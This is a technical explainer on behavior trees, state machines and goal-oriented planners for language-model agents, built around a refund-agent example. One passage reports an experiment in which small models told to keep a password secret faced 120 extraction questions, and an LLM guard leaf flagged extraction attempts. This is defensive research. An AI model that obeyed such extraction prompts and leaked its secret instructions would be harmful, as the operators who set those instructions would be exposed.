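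The finished game had around 50 behaviors in its core structure, and some parents had to choose among ten to twenty children. Writing code by hand for each choice was tedious and scaled badly. Another common method gave each child a numerical score and ran the child with the highest score. That worked for two or three children, but with twenty or more it was almost impossible to find numbers that produced a particular set of priorities. Bungie therefore reduced the score to a yes or no for whether the behavior could run now, and relied on its prioritized lists. The program rechecked each list on every tick so that urgent behaviors could interrupt others.

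A fixed order couldn't express every priority. Characters were supposed to fight rather than get into a nearby vehicle, unless the player was in the vehicle. Isla's solution was an "impulse", a trigger that has its own place in the list but points to a behavior defined elsewhere:

1. If the player is in a vehicle, run "enter vehicle"
2. Fight
3. Enter vehicle

The program handled rare events in a similar way. When a leader died, it added a "flee" impulse to the followers' trees for one or two seconds, so it didn't have to test for a dead leader on every tick. Because the impulse was in the tree, higher priorities still took precedence. If the program had instead made the followers flee at once, a follower already climbing into the player's vehicle would have run away too.

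Isla described the structure as a hierarchical finite state machine or a behavior tree, and more precisely as a graph, since one behavior could appear in several places. He did not present it as a replacement for state machines. His account does not include the statuses Success, Failure and Running, only a yes-or-no test of whether a behavior can run. It is good evidence for prioritized lists with interruption, but the argument for trees over state machines comes from later work.

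### Function calls and gotos

Colledanchise and Ögren base that case on an old argument about programming. Early programs often used the goto statement, which jumps to another part of the code and continues from there. In 1968, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra criticized it as an invitation to make a mess of one's program. Modern programs mostly use function calls, which also jump elsewhere but then return to the line that made the call.

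A transition in an FSM resembles a goto because it transfers control to the next state without returning. Each state must specify its successors, and removing a state requires revising every transition that leads to it. A subtree resembles a function because it returns one of three values to its parent, which then selects what runs next. To let customers ask for a human before payment, the shop's designer can insert one branch after "refund already paid?" without changing the others. The same change required five new transitions in the flat FSM but only one in a statechart.

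Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020) formalized the analogy in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*. They define a module as a group of nodes that presents the same fixed interface to everything outside it. In a behavior tree, the modules are exactly the subtrees, and replacing one affects the rest of the tree no more than replacing a single action would. Their proof covers sequences, fallbacks, actions and conditions, but not parallel nodes or decorators, so it doesn't strictly apply to the refund tree, whose retry decorators keep a count.

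In practice, the advantage is smaller than the theory suggests. In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) used both structures, with the same underlying skills, to control a robot that moves objects. They made four changes to each controller and counted the nodes and connections they had to add, remove or replace. The hierarchical state machine in this comparison imitated the tree node by node.

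| Change | Behavior tree | Flat FSM | Hierarchical FSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuck in the arm after grasping | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Try a safer route if the first fails | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Dock at the end of the task | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| Recharge whenever the battery is low | 8 | 8 | 17 |

In total, the tree needed 24 edits and the flat FSM 22. A designer can add a branch to a tree by changing only the branch's parent, but a new state in an FSM may require changes to any of the existing states. To change the priority of recharging relative to an emergency shutdown, Iovino and colleagues only had to swap two branches of the tree, whereas in the FSM they would have had to edit every state. Turning a simple chain of five states into a flat FSM that could react to disturbances had already taken 15 edits.

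The robot behaved the same way under both structures, so the benefit of a tree is that it is easier to maintain, and this benefit grows with the size of the task. Either structure would work for an agent as small as the one in the refund example.

### What a tree needs to match a state machine

Colledanchise and Ögren write that a tree can produce any behavior that an FSM can. *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2021) shows that this is true only if the tree can store information.

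They treat a controller as a function *f* that takes all the inputs so far and returns an action. A controller is reactive if only the latest input matters:

f(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ) = r(xₙ)

A pure tree, with no memory nodes or stored variables, is always reactive, while an FSM generally isn't because its current state depends on earlier inputs.

A pure tree cannot implement even a simple instruction such as "do A until it succeeds, then do B forever". If the tree chooses A for some input, it must choose A again when the same input recurs, even after A has succeeded, because it has no record of the success. An FSM would record the success by moving to a second state.

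Memory nodes solve this problem but not every other. Biggar and colleagues constructed a three-state machine in which control can pass back and forth between B and C without returning to A. When a tree tries to imitate it, one of the steps makes the whole tree return Failure. This clears the memory, and the next tick starts again at A, while the FSM would have gone on to C. The full ranking, where ⊂ means "can express strictly less than", is:

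pure trees ⊂ trees with memory nodes ⊂ trees with a stored variable = FSMs

To copy an FSM exactly, a designer can number its states and store the current number in a variable that the whole tree can read and write. The tree then has one branch per state, which checks the number, performs that state's action and writes the number of the next state. This works, but it makes the tree harder to read, because the order of the branches no longer means anything and no branch makes sense without the others. Biggar and colleagues conclude that designers who want this behavior should use an FSM instead.

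Conditions about the past cause a milder form of the same problem. Biggar and colleagues compare "have opened door" with "door open". The first depends on what the robot did earlier, which the tree doesn't show, while anyone can check the second by looking at the door. Likewise, to check "refund already paid?", the shop should query the payment system instead of relying on the agent's earlier note. The query would also find a refund that a human colleague had paid.

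Many tasks have distinct stages and also need quick reactions within each stage. Biggar and colleagues suggest using an FSM to switch between modes and a separate tree to control each mode. Iovino and colleagues cite a robot built this way, whose human users could control the switching.

### What goes wrong in large trees

Rechecking conditions can take a lot of computation, and Colledanchise and Ögren acknowledge that it is infeasible in some applications. Halo 2 saved time by labeling each behavior with the basic conditions it needed, such as being on foot or having an enemy in sight. The program first compared these labels with the character's situation, then ran the full test only on behaviors that matched. For a language model agent, a check may be a paid tool call or another model call, so rechecking can also cost money and add delay.

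Information also flows between nodes along paths that the diagram doesn't show. The only things nodes pass each other directly are ticks and return values, so most libraries add a blackboard, a shared store that every node can read and write. In Dendron, Kelley's library for language model agents, one node can write a result under a name and another can look it up. In the refund tree, Issue refund needs an order number that a different branch stored. If someone copied that action into a tree where nothing stores the number, the diagram would still look correct. Iovino and colleagues advise against blackboard variables because they break modularity.

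That advice is hard to follow in practice. In *Planning for Automated Testing of Implicit Constraints in Behavior Trees*, Köckemann, Calisi and colleagues worked with a company whose warehouse robots run on trees that pass data between nodes. They report that hidden dependencies often cause inconsistencies, even in robots already in commercial use. For each piece of data that a node needs, their software searches for a sequence of events in which the node runs before the data exists. If it finds one, it shows the designer the exact sequence. The method can handle trees of more than 3,000 nodes. Formal verification tools such as *BehaVerify* (2026) also account for blackboard variables.

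Failure is also ambiguous, because a condition returns it when it is false and an action returns it when something has gone wrong. If the payment service is down, Issue refund fails, the main sequence fails, and the root moves on to Explain refusal. A customer with a valid approval is then told they can't have a refund. Filippone and colleagues added a warning about this after experts criticized their first attempt at an if-else structure. They recommend testing both a condition and its opposite, so that an error isn't treated as a "no". Here, the designer could put a condition such as "supervisor declined?" before Explain refusal.

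The order of the branches can make a behavior tree fail even when every branch is correct. Iovino and colleagues describe a robot that must be at the delivery point with a cube in its hand. If the tree checks the location first, the robot drives to the delivery point and then leaves to fetch the cube. As soon as it leaves, the location check fails and it turns back, repeating this forever. The refund tree has a similar flaw. If supervisors usually take more than 15 minutes to answer, the identity check expires each time, the program withdraws the request, and the customer has to start again. Moving the identity check to just before the payment would fix this, but the agent would then discuss orders with people it hadn't identified.

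Such problems are harder to spot as a tree grows, because any branch can interrupt those after it. Iovino and colleagues concede that an FSM is easier to follow while it runs, since the arrows leaving the current state show everything that can happen next. An operator supervising a tree needs more training, although tools that highlight the active nodes help. Bobby Anguelov, a game developer quoted in *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (2020), blames widespread misuse for "monolithic trees" that developers can barely extend or reorganize without breaking working behavior.

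## Language models inside behavior trees

Most leaves in the refund tree are ordinary code, but a language model can take over a leaf to carry out an action, judge a condition, or choose among options the designer attached to a node. The rest of the tree stays as the designer wrote it, so the model affects the route only through the status its leaf returns and whatever the leaf writes to the blackboard.

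| Role | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action leaf | A prompt, often filled in from the blackboard | Text or a tool call, plus a status | The leaf returns Success for poor work |
| Condition leaf | A question and the evidence for answering it | Success or Failure | A wrong answer sends the tick down the wrong branch |
| Chooser | A description of the situation and a list of options | One option, which the program carries out | The model picks a bad option, or the list has no good one |

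### The model as an action leaf

Kelley's Dendron library has a standard node for this role. The designer names a model and two slots on the blackboard. On each tick, the node reads a prompt from the first slot, runs the model and writes the resulting text to the second. A variant also reads an image.

One of Kelley's examples is an agent that holds a spoken conversation. One model transcribes the user's speech, a second writes a reply and a third reads it aloud. The speech models of the time handled long texts poorly, so Kelley added a leaf that splits each reply into sentences using ordinary rules. The chat model didn't have to change, because the leaves interact only by sharing text on the blackboard.

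An action leaf's status is weak evidence of the quality of its work, since the model can produce fluent text that is wrong. Another of Kelley's agents inspects bus stops and street signs through a vehicle's camera. An object detector marks the items of interest, and a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) assesses whether anything needs repair. On about 300 photographs, the agent was right 94% of the time but missed 16% of the sites that needed work. It gave no measure of confidence, so the tree could not identify the doubtful cases.

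In the refund tree, "Explain refusal" suits a model well, because a badly worded explanation doesn't move any money. An action with larger consequences needs a separate check after it.

### The model as a condition leaf

A condition must return Success or Failure, so the program has to turn the model's output into one of the two. Dendron does this without letting the model write freely:

1. The designer writes a question, with gaps that the program fills from the blackboard, and a list of allowed answers.
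2. The program appends each answer to the question and uses the model to compute how probable it is.
3. It selects the most probable answer.
4. A function written by the designer maps that answer to Success or Failure.

Kelley's chat agent uses such a leaf to test whether the user is saying goodbye. It recognizes "peace out!" and "¡Hasta luego!" without the list of farewells that a keyword search would need. The method can choose the wrong answer when an allowed answer has a synonym that isn't on the list. If the list contains "computer" but the model assigns "PC" a higher probability, a worse answer on the list may score higher than "computer". Kelley's remedy is to choose the allowed answers carefully.

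Kelley also used a condition leaf as a guard. Six small open models each received a password with an instruction not to reveal it, followed by 120 questions designed to extract it. On their own, the models kept the password secret in 23% to 80% of cases. In the tree, a condition leaf first prompted the same model to judge whether the user was trying to get the password or the prompt. If the answer was yes, a separate branch handled the question. This raised the rate to at least 95.8% for every model.

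However, Kelley counted only leaked passwords, not harmless questions that the guard turned away. Mistral-7B-Instruct was barely better than chance at telling attacks from harmless questions, yet its tree never leaked the password. It may have flagged almost everything. Kelley also used the best classifier of the six to guard the other models. For one of them, the rate fell from 97.5% to 55.8%, and Kelley did not explain why.

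Condition leaves can also check images. In *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning*, Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2025) built a café robot's behavior tree, whose conditions include "cup contains liquid". The program sends the phrase and a picture from the robot's camera to GPT-4o, which answers yes or no and gives a one-sentence reason. In ten trials with one cup of coffee and one empty cup, the robot took the correct branches eight times. In the other two, GPT-4o mistook a coffee stain for liquid, and the robot tried to pour out an empty cup. Every cup still ended up in the trash, so a check of the final state would not have revealed the mistakes.

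### How reliable model-judged conditions are

A behavior tree may query a model many times in a single run, and the chance of at least one error grows with each query. Suppose that each answer is correct 98% of the time and that errors are independent. The probability that a pass through five conditions is free of errors is then 0.98⁵, or about 90%, and the probability that twenty such passes in a row are all free of errors is about 13%. A later tick can often correct a wrong turn, so the run need not fail, but it can't undo an irreversible action.

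Moon and Cohen (2026), in *Lightweight and Faithful Visual Condition Checking in Behavior Trees*, measured how well whole trees work when a model judges their conditions. They wrote trees for seven simple games and had GPT-4.1-mini judge each condition, such as "Is the target object directly in front of the agent?" The agent succeeded in 84.9% of episodes on average, with success rates ranging from 36.75% at blackjack to 100% at moving a counter along a number line.

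Blackjack depends partly on luck, so the low score there is weak evidence about the conditions. The 82% score on an eight-by-eight grid with holes to avoid is more informative, because that game had no random element and its prompt gave the map and the agent's position in text. The failures on the grid therefore probably came from faulty reasoning or the tree itself more than from misreading the picture.

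GPT-4.1-mini also took about 63 seconds per episode. To speed this up, Moon and Cohen trained small neural networks of 6.6 million parameters each to judge the conditions instead. Some networks learned only by imitating GPT-4.1-mini's answers, some only from whether the agent won, and some from both.

| Judge of the conditions | Average success | Agreement with GPT-4.1-mini | Time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
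| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.9% | 100% by definition | 63 s |
| Small network, imitation only | 59.8% | 90.4% | 0.12 s |
| Small network, reward only | 47.3% | 67.5% | 0.21 s |
| Small network, both | 79.9% | 89.5% | 0.09 s |

Moon and Cohen call the middle column accuracy, but it measures agreement with GPT-4.1-mini, and they did not check whether that model's answers were correct. The networks trained by imitation alone agreed with it slightly more often than those trained both ways, but succeeded far less often. Some wrong answers evidently reduce success much more than others, and an average over all conditions does not show this.

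Training on reward alone can also change what a condition means. On a four-by-four grid, networks trained this way reached the goal in 97.75% of episodes, almost as often as GPT-4.1-mini, but their answers differed from its answers on 27% of the conditions. Training rewarded any set of answers that led to the goal, so a node labeled "Is the goal to the right?" might return Success whenever moving right was useful, wherever the goal was. Moon and Cohen call this semantic drift. It removes a main advantage of a behavior tree, because a person reading the diagram would no longer know what the agent was checking. Their combined method limits the drift by penalizing the network when its answers differ from GPT-4.1-mini's labels.

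The harm a wrong answer does also depends on whether it is a false Failure or a false Success. In *From Dialogue to Execution*, Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that puts replica fruit into a blender. After each action, a vision-language model compares images taken before and after and judges whether the action worked. If not, the robot tries again, and after three failed attempts it calls a member of staff. A false Failure wastes at most the remaining attempts, but a false Success sends the tree on to the next step with the previous one undone, and nothing limits the damage. Suzuki and colleagues therefore recommend returning Failure when in doubt, although they did not measure how often the model was wrong.

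Retries also depend on this judge. An action that works with probability *p* succeeds within three independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. The robot's success rate for inserting a strawberry was 30%, so allowing three attempts would raise it to 66%, but only if the judge detects each failure.

The advice to return Failure when in doubt applies only if repeating the action is harmless. In the refund tree, a false Failure from "refund already paid?" could make the agent pay twice, so the condition should check the payment system rather than rely on a model. Where there is no record to check, a designer can combine several sources of evidence. In *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (2025), separate models judge a step from different sensors, such as a camera and a touch sensor, and the condition combines their judgments by weighted vote.

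### SharedKV-BT and the model as a chooser

A condition leaf reduces the model's judgment to one of two outcomes. *SharedKV-BT* (Wake and Wagle, 2026) gives the model more to decide, by letting it choose a skill and its arguments from a list that depends on the active node. One decision takes four steps:

1. The tick reaches a node such as Acquire, in which a robot arm picks up an object. The node has named fields, each with its own candidates. Under "skill", for example, it offers a direct grasp, an oriented grasp, and a reset followed by another try.
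2. The program describes the task and the current situation in text, and the model scores every candidate.
3. The program takes the highest-scoring candidate in each field and hands the result to a separate system that moves the robot.
4. An evaluator outside the model tests the node's postcondition, such as whether the gripper now holds the object. The tree moves on only if it does.

The score of candidate *c*ᵢ in field *f* is the average log probability of its tokens:

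s(cᵢ | f) = (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ log P(tᵢⱼ | x, p_f, tᵢ,₁ … tᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)

Here *x* is the description of the task and situation, *p_f* is the text that presents the field and its candidates, and tᵢ₁ to tᵢₘᵢ are the candidate's tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens, mᵢ, reduces the advantage of short names. For example, if a one-token candidate has probability 0.5 and a two-token candidate's tokens have probabilities 0.4 and 0.95, the shorter candidate is more probable overall (0.5 against 0.38), but the longer one wins because its average log-probability is higher (−0.48 against −0.69). The scores therefore rank the candidates but do not give the probability that a choice is correct.

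The name SharedKV refers to the key-value cache, the intermediate results a language model stores for text it has already processed. To save time, the program computes the cache for *x* once and reuses it for every candidate. On an older graphics card, a decision took 100 to 134 milliseconds, which was 2.4 to 4.2 times as fast as having the model write its answer token by token from the same options. Reusing the cache accounted for a speedup of about 1.3 to 2.1 times. With only two candidates to score, it was slower than recomputing everything.

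The program chooses each field separately, so the choices may not fit together. A refund agent could select one order and an amount from another. Wake and Wagle designed their nodes so that every combination was valid, and they note that other designs would need an explicit check.

#### What narrowing the options achieved

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm sorted milk, bread, cereal and a can of cola into four bins. The model was Qwen2.5-3B, which is very small by current standards. Wake and Wagle compared nodes that showed the model only their own options with an interface that always showed all five skills, four objects and four destinations.

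The first test ran both versions on 120 saved situations in which the robot had to pick something up. With node-local options, the model chose the correct skill and object in 113 cases, compared with 90 when it had all the options. Its 30 errors with all the options were all wrong objects, while its seven errors with node-local options were all wrong skills, chosen when it should have reset the arm.

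In complete runs, the node-local version sorted all four objects in 18 of 30 episodes, while the version with all the options never did. After picking up an object, the model with all the options kept choosing to pick something up again. The program rejected these choices but did not replace them, so the robot got stuck.

Much of this difference came from the designer rather than the model. Once the robot held an object, the Transport node offered a single skill, moving to the bin, so the model could not choose the wrong one. Wake and Wagle acknowledge that hiding invalid options from the full list would have had the same effect. A developer could do that with a state machine or a few lines of code, so the experiment is better evidence for short lists of options than for behavior trees in particular.

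Short lists were not enough when the model had to write its answer token by token. Given the same node-local options, it got only 68 of the 120 situations right and finished none of the 30 episodes. It chose the direct grasp every time an object needed the oriented one. Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger model, got all 120 situations right and completed 8 of 10 episodes with node-local scoring, but got 90 right and completed no episodes with the full list.

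The order of the candidates also affected the results, although it carried no information. Wake and Wagle tried seven orders, and correct decisions ranged from 90 to 113 with node-local options and from 14 to 90 with the full list. The main experiment happened to use the best of the seven orders for both. Node-local options did better in every order, but the complete runs used only the main experiment's order. The 120 situations also repeated a few basic types, so they provide less evidence than 120 independent tests would.

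#### What the stage limits and the postcondition check prevented

A second experiment separated the effects of the tree from those of the model. Wake and Wagle saved the model's scores at 15 points during a task of stacking one block on another. They replayed the same scores under different rules, so any difference in the results had to come from the rules.

- With both the stage limits and the postcondition check, no errors occurred.
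- Without the stage limits, the model's top choice was "done" in 10 of the 15 states, before the robot had grasped or placed the block.
- Without the postcondition check, the model's report of completion ended the task too early in the same 10 states.
- Without either, both errors occurred in those 10 states.

The saved points came from five runs and covered grasping, placement and completion. The 10 errors apparently occurred in every state where the stack was unfinished, so this model's report of completion was no evidence that the stack was finished. The replay shows what each rule can block, but 15 states from a single task can't show how often such errors would occur elsewhere.

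In complete runs of the stacking task, the model succeeded 10 times out of 10 with the tree and never without it. Across four simulated tasks with a robot arm, the full system completed 102 of 120 episodes. The model issued eight requests to end a task, and the check rejected seven because the work wasn't finished. The robot's movements caused all 18 failures.

A correct choice rarely led to success when the skill that carried it out was unreliable. On a navigation task with five destinations in a kitchen, the tree prevented every out-of-order action, but the robot completed only 1 run in 10 because its route planner usually failed at the first destination. When Wake and Wagle deliberately caused such a failure, the model chose the recovery option in all ten runs, but the recovery worked in only one of them.

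The postcondition check was also unusually reliable because it could read the simulator's internal state. A real robot would have to infer the same facts from its sensors. Software agents can often check more reliably than robots, by querying a database or inspecting a file. SharedKV-BT completed all 12 runs of three simple Windows tasks, such as saving text in Notepad, and the test platform checked the results directly.

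#### When none of the options is right

The scoring method always selects a candidate, even if every candidate is wrong. Suppose a customer wants to exchange the headphones and the active node offers only "check eligibility" and "ask supervisor". One of them will score higher, and the program will run it.

An obvious remedy is to add an "abstain" option. Wake and Wagle tested this on 60 cases, half of which had no valid candidate. The model correctly abstained in 28 of those 30 cases, but chose correctly in only 17 of the 30 that had a valid candidate. It made 45 correct decisions in total, compared with 51 when the same model wrote its answer in the ordinary way.

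A refund agent with this model would seldom take an action that didn't fit, but it would mishandle almost half of the requests it had an option for. Setting a minimum score would not solve the problem, because the scores are not reliable measures of confidence. Larger models may abstain more sensibly, but the experiment did not test any.

A model can also fill in an argument that nobody supplied. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025), Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn typed commands into behaviors for a drone and a four-legged robot. When users asked the robot to move without giving a speed, the system used a default. These movement commands succeeded about 80% to 87% of the time, compared with 94% for all commands. A designer can choose a safe default speed for a robot, but a refund agent should ask the customer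 which order they mean.

### The timing mismatch

Behavior trees are designed for ticks that finish almost instantly. Halo 2 updated its characters 30 times a second, and Kelley's chat agent ticks its tree in a fast loop. In Chekam and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o took from 1.7 to more than 10 seconds to interpret a command, while passing the command on often took a millisecond or less. At 30 ticks a second, a tree that waited for GPT-4o would miss from 51 to more than 300 ticks. A single pass through Kelley's inspection tree could take up to a minute.

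If the program waits for the model during a tick, the tree can't respond when the customer cancels or the identity check expires. A tree without the Running status has the same problem.

Designers can shorten the wait with a smaller model or faster scoring, as Moon and Cohen, and Wake and Wagle, did. Agents that handle text conversations don't need 30 ticks a second, so the program can instead tick the tree whenever a message arrives, a tool returns a result or a timer runs out. Neither measure removes the delay completely, so the program also needs to run slow model calls in the background.

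#### Asynchronous leaves

An action leaf can return Running while a model call continues in the background, but a condition leaf can't. The designer can instead split the judgment into an action that asks the model and conditions that read the stored answer:

```
Sequence
    Fallback
        Condition: answer on record for the latest message?
        Action: ask the model whether the customer still wants a refund
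    Condition: recorded answer is "yes"?
    Action: continue with the refund
```

On the first tick, no answer is stored, so the action starts the call and returns Running. On later ticks, the program still checks everything before this branch. When the answer arrives, the action stores it and returns Success, and the next condition reads it. Keeping the two conditions separate prevents the tree from treating "not known yet" as "no".

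If an earlier branch preempts the call, the program should cancel the request or discard its answer. Otherwise, a late reply could overwrite newer information on the blackboard.

#### Caching and stale answers

Storing an answer also means the program doesn't have to call the model repeatedly, but the designer has to decide when the answer is out of date. Suppose the model is reading a customer's seventh message, which asks for a refund, when an eighth arrives saying "actually, I'll keep them". The model's "yes" is correct for the seventh message but no longer describes what the customer wants. The program can detect this by storing the message number with the answer and comparing it with the number of the latest message.

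This works for a conversation because each message is a distinct event and its text doesn't change. A camera produces a slightly different image many times a second, so a robot can't discard an answer whenever its input changes. Its designer has to set a limit on how long an answer stays valid instead. If the limit is too long, the robot acts on old information, and if it is shorter than the model's response time, every answer expires before it arrives.

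*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) shows that running a model in the background doesn't by itself improve results. Its robot controller is not a behavior tree, but it also has to act faster than its model can respond. A slow vision-language model interprets the scene while a fast component moves the robot using the latest interpretation available. On 50 simulated tasks, this background arrangement succeeded slightly less often than one in which every movement waited for the slow model. Training the fast component on deliberately outdated interpretations raised the background arrangement's success rate by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points.

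A coded condition can't learn to allow for old information, so its designer has to write a rule for when information expires. The rule matters most just before an action that can't be undone. For example, the program should check again that no new message has arrived immediately before "Issue refund". This check is an ordinary lookup, so it doesn't have to wait for a model.

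## Goal-oriented action planning with language models

In goal-oriented action planning (GOAP), a search algorithm works out the order of the steps while the program is running, whereas in state machines and behavior trees the designer sets it. Orkin's team at the game studio Monolith Productions used GOAP for the enemies in the 2005 shooter F.E.A.R.

### How the planner works

GOAP takes its way of describing actions from STRIPS, a problem solver that researchers at Stanford built in 1970. It has four elements:

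- The **world state** is a set of facts, each with a value, such as "weapon loaded: no".
- A **goal** gives the values that certain facts should have.
- An **action** has preconditions, effects and a cost. Reloading, for example, has the effect "weapon loaded: yes".
- A **plan** is a sequence of actions that leads from the current world state to one that meets the goal.

Several plans may reach the same goal, and the planner looks for the one with the lowest total cost. It uses A*, an algorithm that game developers already relied on to find routes across a map. On a map, A* moves from place to place. In planning, it moves from one world state to another, and each action is a step between them. For every state *n* that it reaches, it calculates

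f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where *g* is the cost of the actions so far and *h* is an estimate of the cost still to come. It always continues from the state with the lowest *f*. Orkin suggests using the number of facts that still have the wrong value as *h*. A* finds the cheapest plan as long as *h* never overestimates the remaining cost.

The search can run forward from the current state or backward from the goal. Orkin recommends searching backward because it considers only actions that produce something the plan still needs. A forward search may try many irrelevant actions first.

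Orkin (2006), in *Three States and a Plan*, describes the planner in F.E.A.R. Its world state had one slot per fact, so a soldier could plan with only one weapon and one enemy at a time, and other code chose which. Some conditions took too much computation to keep up to date as facts. Running away, for example, requires a safe path, and the game searched for one only when the planner evaluated that action.

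Carrying out a plan still required a state machine, but one with only three states. These were Goto, Animate and UseSmartObject, which was a variant of Animate. As Orkin points out, game characters only move around and play animations. Taking cover, for example, means going somewhere and then playing a ducking animation. Each action in a plan put the soldier into one of the states and set the destination or the animation.

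A soldier drops its plan when the plan stops being valid or another goal becomes more urgent. If the player holds a door shut, for example, the soldier tries to open it, fails, then makes a new plan and kicks it. If that fails too, the soldier dives through a window and attacks at close range. The program records each failure in a memory that all the goals and actions share, because otherwise the planner would send the soldier back to the same door.

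### What designers gave up

Monolith's designers built spaces with cover, windows and several entrances, and gave each character a set of goals. They scripted individual characters only for moments in the story. The actions available to a character determined how it pursued its goals. Orkin demonstrates this by giving a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, patrolling and killing the enemy. The soldier opens fire. The assassin waits on a wall, then jumps down and lunges. The rat has no way to attack, so the planner finds no plan for killing the enemy and the rat goes on patrolling.

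The programmers saved a lot of work this way. Late in development, they made a flying drone by combining a ghost's actions for moving through the air with the soldier's actions for shooting. Orkin argues that the combinations of behaviors had become unmanageable with hand-written transitions. He doesn't argue that planning made any particular behavior possible for the first time.

In exchange, the designers could no longer read a character's behavior off a diagram. Players saw soldiers flank them, but F.E.A.R. contained no flanking behavior. A soldier ordered to move to new cover sometimes had to go around a wall, and came out at the player's side. Soldiers could also ignore orders from the code that coordinated their squad, for instance to flee from a grenade. Orkin calls this "letting go of the reins" in his 2003 draft. Unplanned flanking makes a shooter more exciting, but an agent that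 reaches a payment by a route its designers didn't plan could cost a shop money.

### The refund plan

For the refund agent, the goal is "refund paid", and all the facts are false at the start. The shop might declare these actions:

| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_identity` | none | identity verified | 1 |
| `fetch_order` | identity verified | order known | 1 |
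| `check_eligibility` | order known | refund authorised | 1 |
| `ask_supervisor` | order known | refund authorised | 5 |
| `issue_refund` | refund authorised | refund paid | 2 |

The planner works backward, so each row below adds an action in front of those already chosen. The supervisor row is an alternative to the eligibility check.

| Action added | Fact still needed | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
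| none | refund paid | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `issue_refund` | refund authorised | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| `check_eligibility` | order known | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| `ask_supervisor` | order known | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| `fetch_order` | identity verified | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| `verify_identity` | none | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The supervisor branch has an *f* of 8, so the search finishes without returning to it. The plan is to verify, fetch, check and refund, at a cost of 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5.

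In the headphones case, `check_eligibility` returns "not eligible". The declared effect has not happened, so "refund authorised" stays false and the program plans again from the actual state. The customer's identity and the order are already known, which leaves two plans:

- `check_eligibility`, then `issue_refund`: 1 + 2 = 3
- `ask_supervisor`, then `issue_refund`: 5 + 2 = 7

The planner picks the lower-cost option and runs the failed check again. The world state is the same as before the first check, so the planner will keep making this choice until something stops it.

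To fix this, the designer can add a fact, "eligibility checked". The check can run only when this fact is false, and it makes the fact true whatever the result. After a refusal, only the plan through the supervisor remains, at a cost of 7, which brings the total for the run to 10 when added to the earlier cost of 3. `ask_supervisor` needs a similar fact, or the program will keep asking a supervisor who has already declined. If the supervisor also refuses, no plan leads to a refund, so the agent needs a less important goal to fall back on, such as "customer has an explanation".

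Banning a second attempt makes sense when the answer won't change, but a check that failed because a server timed out is worth retrying. The designer could instead make the cost of the check rise with each failure. If the check cost 1 plus 5 for every failed attempt, a second attempt and the refund would cost 6 + 2 = 8, so the planner would choose the supervisor, which costs 7.

No action sets "refund authorised" on the basis of a statement in the chat, so no plan can use the customer's claim about a phone call.

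### Search orders the steps and the model does the work

Several software frameworks now put language models inside GOAP actions. The planner chooses the next action, which may call a model to write text or extract data. Koog, LangChain4j and Embabel all do this for Java or Kotlin programs, but they handle the results differently.

Koog's *GOAP agents* gives the example of an agent that outlines, drafts, reviews and publishes an article. For each action, the developer writes a function called a belief, which returns the state that the planner should expect. A separate function does the work and returns the state that actually results. The planner can therefore assume that a difficult task will succeed, while the program can still record that it failed. Costs can depend on the state, and another example counts attempts, so a developer could implement the rising cost described above. However,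 that example doesn't use the count, and the failed task remains available at the same cost.

LangChain4j's planner derives each language model agent's preconditions and effects from the inputs and outputs that a developer declares for it. In a tutorial from Google, five agents produce a humorous article from a message such as "My name is Alice and my zodiac sign is Leo". They extract the name and the sign, write a horoscope, find a news story and combine the results. The horoscope and the news story can come in either order because neither step needs the other, and the tutorial's explanation and log show different orders.

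The code that accompanies Quarkus' *Agentic AI Patterns*, a post by developers who worked on this planner, computes a path before the first step and follows it without replanning between steps. According to LangChain4j's *Class GoalOrientedPlanner*, a run that resumes after an interruption gets a new path based on the outputs it has already stored.

The search in the published code checks only which outputs exist, not what they contain. If `check_eligibility` stored "not eligible" under the name "decision", a payment step that needed a decision would still run next. The developer would have to test the decision inside the payment step. The planner also minimizes the number of steps rather than their total cost. The routes through the eligibility check and the supervisor both take four steps, so the planner does not favor the cheaper one.

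A shortest path never contains a loop, which is a problem for work that needs revision. The Quarkus developers solve this by putting a writer and a scorer in a separate loop, which repeats until the score reaches 0.8 or the loop has run five times. The planner treats the whole loop as a single step.

Embabel comes from Rod Johnson, who also created the long-established Java framework Spring. InfoQ's *Embabel Agent Framework Reaches 1.0* (2026) contrasts it with LangGraph, in which the developer defines the graph of steps in advance. According to *Embabel Agent Release* by Johnson, Hein-Heifetz and colleagues, Embabel infers most conditions from data types. For example, an action that takes a horoscope as input can run only after another action has produced one. Embabel makes a new plan after every action and marks the run as stuck if it can't find one.

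Embabel's *Annotation model* covers results that differ from the prediction. An action can declare several possible return types, and the planner treats all of them as effects. The refund agent's check could return either an approval or a refusal. The planner would assume an approval, but only the object the check actually returned would go on the blackboard. After a refusal, a payment action that requires an approval as input could not run, and the next plan would go through the supervisor.

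By default, Embabel doesn't run the same action twice. It has a named condition for whether each action has run, as *hasRunCondition* documents. This prevents the repeated eligibility check without extra work, but it would also stop a customer who mistyped an email address from trying again, unless the developer allowed `verify_identity` to rerun.

| | Koog | LangChain4j | Embabel |
|---|---|---|---|
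| Where preconditions and effects come from | Functions that the developer writes | Declared inputs and outputs | Data types, plus conditions that the developer adds |
| What the search minimizes | Total cost | Number of steps | Total cost |
| What counts as the actual result | The state that the action's code returns | Any output with the expected name | An object of the expected type |
| What prevents a repeated failure | A precondition, if the developer writes one | The program goes through its list once | The default setting |

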